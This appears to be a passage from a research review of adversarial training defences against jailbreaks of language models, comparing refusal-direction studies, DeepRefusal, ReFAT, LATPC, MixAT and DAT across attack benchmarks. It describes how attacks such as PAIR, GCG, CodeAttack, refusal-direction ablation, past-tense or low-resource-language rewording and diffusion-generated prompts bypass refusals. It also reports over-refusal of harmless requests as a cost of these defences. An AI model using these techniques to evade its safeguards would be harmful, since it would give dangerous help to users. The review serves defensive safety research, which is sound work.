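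### Do jailbreaks share a mechanism?

Later studies suggest that one direction is too simple a description. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured two directions in Llama 3.1 8B. One reflects whether the model registers a request as harmful, and they measured it at the last token of the request. The other reflects whether the model is about to refuse, and they measured it a little later, in the formatting tokens that follow the request. Successful jailbreaks affected the two in different ways:

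| Attack | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Role play | Stays active | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Stays active |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in a code-completion task | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The PAIR result seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who found that PAIR lowers the refusal feature. But the two groups may have measured different things. Yu and colleagues measured activations at the end of the user's message, so what they measured may be closer to the harmfulness direction in *HARC*. That would reconcile the PAIR results but make the role-play result harder to explain.

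*NeuroBreak* (2025) also reports that some attack families exploited a common weakness, while rewritten instructions took a separate, stealthier path.

Models also represent refusal differently for different kinds of prompt. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed refusal directions for 11 sets of prompts, including unsafe requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond a model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them made the model refuse more prompts of every kind. After the safety direction was removed, the model still refused about 30% to 50% of several kinds of prompt unrelated to safety, but it refused almost no harmful requests. A single direction is therefore still a fair approximation for the requests that matter here.

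Chua and colleagues built a defence that trains the model to activate their two directions together. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced PAIR's success rate from 47% to 6%, but CodeAttack's only from 35% to 29%. CodeAttack prompts barely activate either direction, so the training had almost nothing to strengthen. ReFAT ought to suit this case better, because it trains the model to refuse when the refusal signal is missing.

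### DeepRefusal: one fixed direction and a written opening

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a related method, DeepRefusal, on CodeAttack. DeepRefusal computes one refusal direction before training and keeps it fixed. During training, it removes that direction at random layers and tokens, including tokens in the answer. It selects each layer with probability 0.5, and each token within a selected layer with probability 0.5, so it edits any given activation about a quarter of the time.

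DeepRefusal also trains on a written attack, prefilling. Some training examples begin with the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model has to break off and refuse. Prefilling is therefore not an unseen style in the tests.

Xie and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3 8B with and without each part, which allows a direct comparison between editing activations and training on written examples. The table gives success rates in per cent.

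| Training | Hand-written templates | CodeAttack | GCG | Prefilling | Direct ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training alone | 3.0 | 58.8 | 62 | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| With harmful openings | 4.5 | 46.7 | 50 | 3.0 | 77.7 |
| With the direction removed | 0.0 | 5.2 | 50 | 83.7 | 0.0 |
| With both (DeepRefusal) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Removing the refusal direction during training accounted for nearly all of the protection against CodeAttack, a style absent from training. It did not help against prefilling, which required a written example of the attack, and GCG's success rate fell sharply only when training used both removal and written attacks. So even on one model, whether edited activations can replace written attacks depends on the attack. The GCG test used at most 100 requests, but three runs with different random seeds gave similar results.

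DeepRefusal cut CodeAttack's success rate to 0.2% or less on Llama 3, Llama 2 and Gemma, but only from 86.5% to 73.5% on Mistral 7B. Mistral complied with more than a third of plain harmful requests before this training, so it may have started with a weaker refusal direction. Xie and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Xie and colleagues tested DeepRefusal on harmful requests in Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam, with no extra training in those languages. Attack success rates on Llama 3 fell from between 20% and 29% to below 1%, and no model exceeded 6% in any language. The test differs from the Italian failure, where the request was in English and an optimised suffix changed the language of the answer, but it suggests that a direction computed in one language can help protect a model in others.

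The trained Llama 3 was better protected, but it refused about 29% of a set of harmless requests that look harmful, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, fell from 6.89 to 5.94. Over-refusal increased when Xie and colleagues removed the direction more often, reaching 49.5% of the harmless requests when they removed it everywhere.

They also tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does. Direct ablation then succeeded 75.8% of the time, against 10.4% for ReFAT in its original study. They found the recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal. But their ablation attack was also stronger than the one Yu and colleagues used, breaking the original Llama 3 on 92.5% of requests rather than 53.3%. Prefilling also succeeded 76.2% of the time against this variant, which suggests that something else about the training may have gone wrong.

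### LATPC, and ReFAT in other hands

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration*, thought that ReFAT removes too much. Some of the numbers in the refusal feature may reflect the topics of the sample prompts and have little to do with refusal. Their method, LATPC, pairs harmful requests with harmless ones and looks at how the difference varies from pair to pair. It keeps the 30% of dimensions where the difference is most stable:

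$$h' = h - \lambda\, M \odot \bar{d}, \qquad \lambda = 0.6$$

Here d̄ is the average difference, M is 1 for the dimensions it keeps and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The choice of dimensions has a weakness. If harmful and harmless requests always have the same value in some dimension, the difference there is perfectly stable but zero, so subtracting it does nothing.

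LATPC adds a second stage when the model is in use. A simple classifier at each layer checks for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. When it detects one, LATPC shifts the activation just far enough towards the harmless side to make a needless refusal less likely.

Yi and colleagues compared LATPC with their own runs of ReFAT and targeted LAT. The adaptive attack in the table combines a prompt template with a random search over tokens. All figures are percentages on HarmBench, except over-refusal, which they measured with OR-Bench.

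| Model | Defence | PAIR | Hand-written templates | Adaptive attack | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 62.4 | 5.2 | 91.8 | 10.0 |
| | Targeted LAT | 11.3 | 0.0 | 12.9 | 44.6 |
| | ReFAT | 23.9 | 0.7 | 88.1 | 29.2 |
| | LATPC | 17.0 | 0.0 | 13.8 | 26.2 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 85.5 | 77.4 | 94.3 | 22.5 |
| | ReFAT | 72.3 | 43.4 | 96.9 | 45.7 |
| | LATPC | 37.7 | 14.5 | 26.4 | 45.0 |

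ReFAT barely slowed the adaptive attack on Llama and didn't slow it at all on Mistral. On Mistral, PAIR and the hand-written templates also succeeded far more often than in the original study, where PAIR succeeded 21.8% of the time and the templates 6.5%. On Llama, targeted LAT now defends against PAIR better than ReFAT does, reversing the original ranking. Yi and colleagues had an interest in their own method doing well and may not have found ReFAT's best settings. Even so, ReFAT's advantage over LAT against rewording is too fragile to rely on.

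LATPC's success against the adaptive attack is difficult to credit to its training. On Llama, the attack succeeded 13.8% of the time with the second stage and 67.9% without it, even though the second stage is meant to reduce refusals. On Mistral, the second stage had the expected effect, raising the attack's success rate from 10.7% to 26.4% while cutting over-refusal from 83.1% to 45.0%. The Llama result also depended on the requests. On AdvBench, the adaptive attack succeeded 63% of the time against the same trained model, compared with 76% against the original.

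### What happens to the refusal feature after training

ReFAT should leave a model that no longer depends on one direction. Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026) tested this on Llama 3.2 1B in *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* They computed the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, removed that direction from the model, and repeated both steps on the edited model. Without ReFAT, the model's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell clearly below 30% after four removals. Reaching that level took nine removals after one epoch of ReFAT (one pass through the training data) and 12 after three epochs.

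They also used gradient descent to search for the most damaging set of directions to remove. With 16 directions removed, the original model refused 26.8% of harmful prompts and the one-epoch ReFAT model refused 75.8%. With only one removed, the gap was much smaller (53.0% versus 60.0%).

However, the ReFAT models also refused 21% to 24% of harmless prompts before any attack, compared with 7.8% for the untouched model. Yu and colleagues had found that ReFAT raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts by at most four percentage points, but their training data included other examples from XSTest, which probably kept the increase small. In a smaller experiment, Merchan and colleagues added a loss that keeps the model's predictions close to the original's. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 27.2% with ReFAT alone to 1.6%, but the MMLU score was 3.7 points below the untouched model's. They ran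 each version once and didn't test written jailbreaks.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions in Llama 2 7B, although it might be expected to spread refusal over many, since its adversary can attack any of them. They compared the original chat model with one trained on embedding perturbations and another trained with untargeted LAT at the fourth layer, using Casper and colleagues' code. They took the differences in activation between the harmful and harmless prompts in 100 pairs and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors.

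| Training | Share of variation in the top two directions (%) | Harmful requests refused after ablation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 54 | 20.4 |
| Embedding perturbations | 49 | 38.1 |
| Untargeted LAT | about 75 | 16.9 |

LAT concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in two directions. Abbas and colleagues conclude that this made refusal easier to remove, but the gap between LAT and the original model is small enough to be due to chance. The advantage of embedding perturbations is much clearer. The attack also removed only one direction, while most of the extra concentration under LAT came from the second, whose share grew from about 5% to 20%.

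Of the refusal directions tested, the one taken from the LAT model was the most effective against all three models. The LAT model resisted attacks using the original model's direction somewhat better than attacks using its own. But someone who has downloaded a LAT model's weights can compute that model's own direction from a few hundred prompts, so this extra resistance offers little protection.

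## Combining activation noise with written attacks: the MixAT study

On Llama 3, DeepRefusal stopped GCG only when its training combined edited activations with a written attack. In *MIXAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues tried a similar combination with a much broader set of texts. Their method, MixAT, generates persuasive paraphrases of harmful requests and then perturbs their embeddings. They also trained models on the perturbations alone and on the paraphrases alone, which makes the study the most direct test so far of whether one can replace the other.

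### How MixAT builds a training example

The paraphrases come from PAP, an attack with a catalogue of 40 persuasion strategies. In one example, a demand for propaganda about the Khmer Rouge becomes an anecdote about elderly neighbours, followed by a polite request for a thoughtful article. A training step then goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of harmful requests. With probability α, normally 0.5, replace them with paraphrases that use randomly chosen strategies.
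2. Run CAT's ten-round search for an embedding perturbation, starting from the paraphrase if there is one and otherwise from the plain request.
3. Update the model with CAT's losses.

For comparison, Dékány and colleagues built a variant named DualAT, which alternates between the two attacks and never combines them. Some batches contain paraphrases with no perturbation, and the others contain perturbed plain requests. The two methods therefore cover different sets of changes:

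$$S_{\text{MixAT}} = \{x' + \delta : x' \in R(x),\; \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon\}, \qquad S_{\text{DualAT}} = R(x) \,\cup\, \{x + \delta : \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon\}$$

R(x) is the set of paraphrases of request x. For MixAT it must include x itself, since half the batches use plain requests. MixAT puts a ball of radius ε around every paraphrase, while DualAT has a single ball around the original request and treats each paraphrase as an isolated point. If a real attack is worded similarly but not identically to a known paraphrase, only MixAT's training may have covered it.

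Dékány and colleagues looked for support for this picture by measuring how similar one request was to attacked versions of it. The plain request had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with its perturbed version, 0.80 with a paraphrase and 0.79 with a perturbed paraphrase, so the paraphrase accounted for nearly all of the combined attack's drop in similarity. Because the comparison covers only one request, it is little more than an illustration, and the case for MixAT rests on the attack results.

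### Counting a request as broken if any attack works

An attacker can try several styles and needs only one to work. Dékány and colleagues therefore report an any-attack success rate, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeds.

Suppose researchers test a model on ten requests. One attack breaks requests 1 and 2, another breaks requests 3 and 4, and a third breaks only request 5. No attack succeeds more than 20% of the time, but together they break five requests out of ten, so the any-attack rate is 50%. If all three attacks had broken only requests 1 and 2, it would have been 20%. In general,

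$$\max_a \text{ASR}_a \;\le\; \text{any-attack rate} \;\le\; \min\Big(1,\; \sum_a \text{ASR}_a\Big)$$

The rate is close to the lower limit when the attacks all succeed on the same requests, and close to the upper limit when each succeeds on different ones.

Adding an attack to the test can raise the any-attack rate but never lower it, so rates from studies with different attacks aren't comparable. The judge's false alarms also add up. If the judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly marking each of six attacks as successful, a perfect defence would have an any-attack rate of about 6%.

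### Llama 3: each kind of training leaves a different gap

Like the first tests of CAT, the main experiments used 40 requests from HarmBench. The table gives success rates in per cent for Llama 3 8B. The human-written jailbreaks are prompts that people had shared online. The last column gives the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered.

| Training | Plain request | PAP | TAP | PAIR | AutoDAN | GCG | Human-written | Any attack | XSTest answered |
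|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 45 | 47.5 | 67.5 | 22.5 | 47.5 | 82.5 | 90 | 98.0 |
| CAT, retrained | 0 | 30 | 47.5 | 70 | 0 | 7.5 | 5 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| LAT, released model | 2.5 | 22.5 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 40 | 63.6 |
| LAT, retrained | 2.5 | 30 | 20 | 37.5 | 0 | 17.5 | 52.5 | 67.5 | 84.4 |
| Paraphrases alone | 22.5 | 2.5 | 15 | 22.5 | 10 | 52.5 | 40 | 70 | 84.4 |
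| DualAT | 0 | 10 | 7.5 | 25 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 37.5 | 32.8 |
| MixAT | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 22.5 | 0 | 25 | 40.0 |
| MixAT with GCG examples | 0 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 15 | 47.6 |

CAT cut GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5% and that of human-written jailbreaks from 82.5% to 5%, but it did nothing against PAIR, which still succeeded on 70% of the requests. Training on paraphrases alone reduced PAIR's success rate to 22.5% but left GCG's at 52.5%, slightly above its rate against the original model. It also barely changed the success rate of plain requests, presumably because the model had been trained to refuse only paraphrased versions of them.

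Each of these models looks well defended if the test leaves out the attack that works against it. Their any-attack rates were 82.5% and 70%, not far below the 90% for a model with no defence.

MixAT kept most of the protection from both methods and brought the any-attack rate down to 25%. GCG accounted for nearly all of the remaining successful attacks. The seven columns add up to 27.5%, so the any-attack rate is close to the formula's upper limit, which means the few successful attacks hardly overlapped. When GCG examples made up 10% of the training mix, GCG's success rate fell to 2.5% and the any-attack rate to 15%.

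MixAT trained on PAP's strategies, so PAP isn't an unseen attack here. PAIR and TAP were absent from training, but they also reword requests in fluent prose and may well produce some of the same strategies. AutoDAN and the human-written jailbreaks, whose success rates both fell to zero, are better evidence that training on paraphrases and perturbations together generalises. However, CAT had already achieved most of that reduction without any written attacks.

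Training on perturbations alone was also enough to defend against attacks in unusual formats. On Llama 3, an attack that hides words in pictures made of text characters succeeded 68% of the time against the original model, 2% against CAT and the released LAT model, and never against MixAT. An attack that turns requests into a structured query language gave similar results on Qwen2.5 14B. MixAT did slightly worse than the others against one few-shot attack, which succeeded 8% of the time against MixAT and never against CAT or LAT. Perturbation-only training is weakest against fluent rewording, as it was in the first tests of CAT.

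The pattern held on five other models. These are any-attack rates in per cent, with XSTest scores in the last two columns:

| Model | Original | CAT | Paraphrases alone | MixAT | XSTest answered, CAT | XSTest answered, MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100 | 67.5 | 77.5 | 15 | 50.0 | 74.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 100 | 95 | 100 | 52.5 | 68.8 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 90 | 82.5 | 70 | 25 | 48.4 | 40.0 |
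| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 82.5 | 67.5 | 12.5 | 73.2 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 92.5 | 85 | 15 | 52.4 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100 | 82.5 | 100 | 7.5 | 42.0 | 47.2 |

MixAT had by far the lowest rate on every model. Mistral was again the hardest to protect. After MixAT, GCG still succeeded against it 40% of the time and PAIR 25%.

The abstract summarises these results as under 20% for MixAT and over 50% for earlier defences. This is too favourable to MixAT, which scored 25% on Llama 3 and 52.5% on Mistral, while the released LAT model scored 40%.

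### What the perturbations add to the paraphrases

Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr with MixAT and varied the share of training batches that contained paraphrases. The any-attack rate was 75% with no paraphrases and 22.5% with paraphrases in only 10% of batches. MixAT had a lower rate than DualAT at eight of the nine shares between 10% and 90%. This is better evidence for combining the attacks than the five-request difference on Llama 3.

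The cleanest comparison is at 100%, where every harmful example is a paraphrase and the only difference is whether training perturbs it:

| Training on Zephyr 7B | Plain request | PAIR | GCG | Human-written | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases, no perturbation | 17.5 | 15 | 55 | 57.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Perturbed paraphrases | 7.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 93.6 |

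Neither model saw a GCG suffix in training, and the perturbations cut GCG's success rate from 55% to 2.5%. Over-refusal barely increased, unlike with most defences in this field. This was a single run on one base model, and Dékány and colleagues still chose 50% as their default because they found the region around it more stable. The comparison would be worth repeating on Llama 3, where MixAT's over-refusal is much worse.

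The kind of written attack also matters, because perturbing one kind does not make up for leaving out another. Another MixAT experiment perturbed GCG examples instead of paraphrases. On Llama 3, GCG's success rate was 5%, but PAIR still succeeded 55% of the time and the any-attack rate was 67.5%. This is probably because GCG adds a suffix but leaves the request's wording unchanged, so training on GCG examples, even perturbed ones, gives the model little practice with reworded requests.

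#### Attacks prepared in advance

Developers could save compute by preparing all the attacks before training starts, but this weakened the defense when Dékány and colleagues tested it. Their static version of MixAT computed every attack against the original model. The share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama 3. On Llama 3, PAIR's success rate rose to 30% and GCG's to 40%.

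A perturbation that works against the original model may stop working after a few updates. The static version would still train on it, whereas normal MixAT searches for a new perturbation against the current model.

This probably applies more to the perturbations than to the text. When MixAT added GCG examples prepared in advance but still computed fresh perturbations, the any-attack rate was 5% on Llama 3 and 15% on Zephyr. With freshly generated GCG examples, the rates were 15% and 7.5%. Neither version was consistently better, so a fixed collection of written attacks may be good enough as long as training keeps computing new perturbations around each one.

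Training Llama 3 with MixAT took 1 hour 40 minutes on one H200 graphics processor, and generating the paraphrases cost less than a dollar. Adding fresh GCG examples, which are optimised suffixes, raised the time to almost 13 hours. The usual complaint that training on written attacks is slow therefore applies to optimised suffixes but not to paraphrases, although someone still had to compile the 40 paraphrasing strategies.

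### The trouble with reproducing LAT

MixAT perturbs embeddings, and none of the study's experiments combined paraphrases with perturbations of the hidden layers. The study's evidence on LAT comes from comparing it with MixAT.

Two LAT versions of Llama 3 gave very different results. The one Sheshadri and colleagues released had an any-attack rate of 40%, close to DualAT's 37.5%, even though its latent training used no written attack styles. It also answered nearly twice as many harmless XSTest requests as DualAT. This suggests that perturbing hidden layers replaced a good part of the protection that the paraphrases provided.

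Dékány and colleagues could not reproduce that model with the public code. Their retrained version was less robust than the released model, with an any-attack rate of 67.5%, and human-written jailbreaks worked on it 52.5% of the time. It also answered more harmless requests, which might suggest that they had trained it less, but it scored lower on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Its score was 57.9%, compared with 73.1% for the released model and 79.1% for the original.

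On Zephyr, for which no LAT model was available, they trained two:

| Zephyr 7B | Any attack (%) | XSTest answered (%) | ARC-Easy (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 98.8 | 81.0 | 56.2 |
| LAT with a KL penalty | 97.5 | 93.2 | 50.3 | 55.4 |
| LAT with ordinary fine-tuning | 52.5 | 38.4 | 31.7 | 22.9 |

The second model's MMLU score is no better than random guessing on four-option questions, and attacks still succeeded on more than half of the requests. Dékány and colleagues report that LAT was hard to tune because small gains in robustness repeatedly came with steep losses in usefulness.

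The MixAT team may not have found LAT's best settings, just as Yi and colleagues may not have found ReFAT's, so the retrained models are weak evidence about how well LAT can work. They are better evidence about what a developer should expect when applying LAT to a new model, for which no LAT version has been released.

### How much the numbers can bear

If 10 of 40 requests are broken, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 14% to 40%. The difference between MixAT and CAT on Llama 3 is 23 requests, which is too large to be due to chance. The differences between MixAT, DualAT and the released LAT model are five or six requests, and a second set of 40 could plausibly rank them differently.

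Attack success rates also vary from run to run. Dékány and colleagues ran PAIR three times against the same CAT-trained Zephyr, and it succeeded 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of the time. The any-attack rate for that model ranged from 40% to 70%. CAT's 70% for PAIR on Llama 3 comes from one run, so the size of that gap is very uncertain. MixAT's any-attack rate was steadier over three runs, at 12.5%, 17.5% and 15%.

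When the test used 240 requests instead of 40 and left out the slow GCG attack, MixAT's any-attack rate on Zephyr rose from zero to 6.7%, and CAT's fell from 70% to 56.2%. The small sample had made MixAT look slightly better than it was, but its rate was still about 50 points lower than CAT's.

The main result for Zephyr, MixAT's any-attack rate, is also inconsistent, at 12.5% in the text and 15% in the results table. The table of repeated runs has the same scores for five of the attacks but omits the human-written jailbreaks, and its any-attack rate is 12.5%. The lower figure therefore probably excludes those jailbreaks, so 15% is the better one to use. The figures for the static version of Llama 3 differ in a similar way, at 52.5% in the text and 55% in the table.

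Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that researchers often fail to standardise or clearly report technical settings such as quantization, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory. The main results in the MixAT study come from models trained and tested at 4-bit precision, where the any-attack rate on Zephyr was 15% for MixAT and 67.5% for CAT. Without quantization, the rates rose to 22.5% and 90%. Both the CAT and MixAT runs also used the original CAT code, which had a bug, but fixing it made no significant difference in the study's tests.

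### The price in refused requests

The Llama 3 model trained with MixAT answered 40% of the harmless XSTest requests, down from 98%. Its MT-Bench score for conversation quality fell from 68.6 to 53.1, whereas the released LAT model scored 67.1. Dékány and colleagues conclude that MixAT offers the best trade-off between robustness and usefulness. That is reasonable for Zephyr. On Llama 3, however, the released LAT model is somewhat less robust but handles harmless requests much better, so the choice between them depends on how much needless refusals matter.

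XSTest scores also vary between training runs. Three Zephyr models trained with MixAT, differing only in random seed, answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the harmless requests but had the same any-attack rate. Developers could therefore train several copies and keep the most helpful one. They can also weaken MixAT's effect after training, because it stores its changes in a small set of add-on weights. On Zephyr, scaling these weights down by up to half kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness.

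Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, independently tested the released MixAT model with GCG examples, the released LAT model and their own version of CAT, all based on Llama 3 8B, on 100 requests. PAIR succeeded 3% of the time against MixAT, 15% against LAT and 13% against CAT. MixAT still did best, but the rate for CAT was far below the 70% in the original study. Hu and colleagues used a different attacking model and ran PAIR as one long conversation instead of 20 short ones. Even against the undefended model, PAIR succeeded only 30% of the time.

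LAT's advantage on harmless requests also disappeared. The three defended models answered between 44% and 46% of XSTest, compared with 66% for the undefended model. MixAT resisted PAIR and GCG well, but prompts that another model generated from harmful answers jailbroke it on most of the requests.

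## A 2026 test of coverage: prompts generated from harmful answers

The generated prompts that jailbroke MixAT on most requests worked even more often against CAT and LAT. Hu and colleagues think all three methods fail because they train the model thoroughly around the prompts in their training data, but those prompts cover too little of what people could write. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a second language model to supply more prompts and perturbs the embeddings of each one.

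### Two ways for training to fall short

Adversarial training aims for a low loss on every prompt that could draw out a harmful answer. In practice it measures the loss only on the prompts in its training data, and only under the perturbations that its inner step finds. Let R_pop be the average worst-case loss over all the prompts people could write, R_emp the same average over the training prompts, and R̂ the training loss under the perturbations actually found. Then

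$$R_{\text{pop}} \;=\; \hat{R} \;+\; \underbrace{(R_{\text{emp}} - \hat{R})}_{\text{local worst case missed}} \;+\; \underbrace{(R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{emp}})}_{\text{prompts not covered}}$$

Hu and colleagues describe the last two terms in words. The first is large if the inner step misses the most damaging change near a training prompt, and the second is large if the training prompts represent real ones poorly.

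Suppose there are 100 ways to ask for the same harmful answer. The training data contains 5 of them, and the permitted perturbations around those 5 reach another 15. A perfect inner step would make the model safe on those 20 prompts. It would guarantee nothing about the other 80, although the model might refuse some of them because of what it learned from the 20. Developers would need larger perturbations or more prompts to cover the rest.

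Hu and colleagues argue that recent methods have focused on the local term and neglected coverage. They also distinguish GCG suffixes, which exploit the quirks of one model and often fail on others, from natural sentences that tend to precede harmful answers in ordinary text. Such sentences may work on many models because developers train different models on much of the same text.

### Past-tense and translated requests

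Their two examples of poor coverage are requests in the past tense and requests in another language. Neither needs any optimisation.

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a language model reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, with up to 20 attempts per request. Seven of the eight models they tested gave a harmful answer to more than half of the requests. One of the seven was R2D2, which had been trained against GCG. It gave harmful answers to 98% of the reworded requests, compared with 23% of the direct ones.

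They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense versions of 50 requests, paired with refusals, and tested it on the other 50. When these examples made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero, but refusals of harmless borderline requests rose from 3% to 22%.

Translation had jailbroken GPT-4 a year earlier. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but with 79% in at least one of four low-resource languages (languages with little text available for training). Individually, those four languages had success rates of 16% to 53%, and no language with more training text exceeded 15%.

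Some research suggests that models represent the same idea similarly in different languages, so refusal training in English can carry over to other languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that models represent past and present tense differently, which would explain why refusal doesn't carry over from one tense to the other, but they didn't test this. If they are right, perturbing the activations of an English request should help more against translation than against a change of tense.

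Later retests had mixed results. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, wrote 60 requests about crimes and frauds familiar in Nigeria and tested three leading models of late 2025 in English and Hausa. Past-tense versions got unsafe answers 84.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the present tense and 42.8% for the future. The gap may overstate the danger, because some of the requests were fairly mild, such as one about cheating in exams, and a question about how students used to cheat is partly about history.

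Hausa had no consistent effect on safety. GPT-5.1 was 14.6 percentage points less safe in Hausa than in English, Claude Opus 4.5 was 7.5 points safer, and Gemini 3 Pro was about the same in both. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reran an older multilingual test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. For the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the gap between low-resource and high-resource languages was at most one point.

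But *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for four West African languages, reports that refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in those languages. Its requests use framings a native speaker might choose, so they differ from English requests in framing as well as language.

Smaller open models, the kind used in most LAT studies, still have the problem. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models often answer harmful requests in low-resource languages even though their activations still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. This is encouraging for latent training because the activations already contain the information needed for a refusal.

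### Writing a prompt to fit an answer

To cover more prompts, Hu and colleagues needed to generate many that would plausibly lead to a given harmful answer. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can produce an answer to fit a prompt but can't easily do the reverse. A diffusion language model starts with a sequence of blanks and fills them in over several passes, in any order. Given an answer and a blank prompt, it fills in a prompt that fits.

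Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, introduced this method as an attack. The generator has no access to the target model. With 2,000 prompts per request, the attack succeeded on 98% of requests against the released LAT model and 88% against MixAT. None of the five comparison attacks succeeded on more than 20% against LAT or 2% against MixAT. With 100 prompts per request, the diffusion attack also succeeded on 53% of requests against ChatGPT-5 with its minimum thinking budget.

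Lüdke and colleagues compared three generators and found that those trained on more text broke the defended models more often. The generated prompts are also fluent, so a filter for gibberish would miss them.

### How DAT trains

DAT turns the attack into training data. Lüdke, Günnemann and Schwinn worked on both studies. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take 100 harmful behaviours from the training part of HarmBench, each with a harmful answer y.
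2. For each answer, have a diffusion model named LLaDA-8B generate 1,000 prompts.
3. Try every prompt on the model that needs protection, and keep the 16 that get the most harmful answers by StrongREJECT score. This leaves 1,600 prompts.
4. Run CAT on these prompts, searching for a damaging perturbation of the embeddings around each one.

With δ* for the perturbation that the inner step finds, the outer step minimises

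$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid y)}\Big[\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta^*) - \log f_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x+\delta^*)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Here p(x | y) is the generator's distribution of prompts for the answer y. The two terms in brackets are CAT's away and toward losses, and the KL penalty is the one from targeted LAT.

Hu and colleagues changed CAT in three ways, both within DAT and in the CAT model they compared it with. They replaced the utility loss with the KL penalty, removed the floors under the safety losses, and set the perturbation bound so high that it has no effect. Only the number of search steps, 20 for Llama 3, limits how far a perturbation can go.

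The last change makes the comparison with CAT more informative because it helps show whether larger perturbations can make up for missing prompts. Generated prompts still broke CAT on 88% of requests, even though its perturbations had no effective bound here.

DAT perturbs only embeddings. Hu and colleagues didn't perturb hidden layers around the generated prompts, so their study can't show whether LAT would benefit from better coverage as much as CAT did.

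### What the bound allows

Hu and colleagues also proved that a good generator brings the training objective close to the real one. Let R_diff be the average worst-case loss over prompts from the generator, and suppose the loss always lies between −M and M. Then

$$|R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}}| \;\le\; 2M\varepsilon$$

In this formula, ε is the generator's error, not the size of a perturbation. It is the average total variation distance between the distribution of real prompts for a harmful answer and the generator's distribution. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

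At ε = 0.3, the bound allows a gap of 0.6M. If M is 10 and training reduces the average loss on generated prompts to 1, the average on real prompts could be as high as 7. At ε = 1, the permitted gap is 2M, the whole range of the loss, so the bound doesn't constrain the loss on real prompts.

Nobody knows ε for LLaDA, because nobody can list the real distribution of harmful prompts. It may well be close to 1, because small differences in the probability of each word add up over a whole prompt, so two good language models can give the same prompt very different probabilities.

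The theorem also describes a somewhat different procedure from the one Hu and colleagues ran. It concerns the average over everything the generator might produce, whereas DAT trained on the 16 most effective prompts out of 1,000, for just 100 behaviours. The theorem also requires a bounded loss. Hu and colleagues say developers can ensure this by clipping the loss, but their experiments removed CAT's limits on it.

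A more basic problem is that R_pop averages over natural text, and an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. If a jailbreak is very rare in ordinary writing, a model can fail on it every time and still have a low R_pop. The theorem gives a reason to expect better generators to help on average, but it doesn't guarantee protection against a particular attack.

### Results on Llama 3

Hu and colleagues tested each model on 100 requests from JailbreakBench. They repeated each plain request 1,000 times and also gave Best-of-N 1,000 attempts per request. All figures are percentages, and the MixAT model is the version trained with GCG examples.

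| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request, repeated | Generated prompts | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
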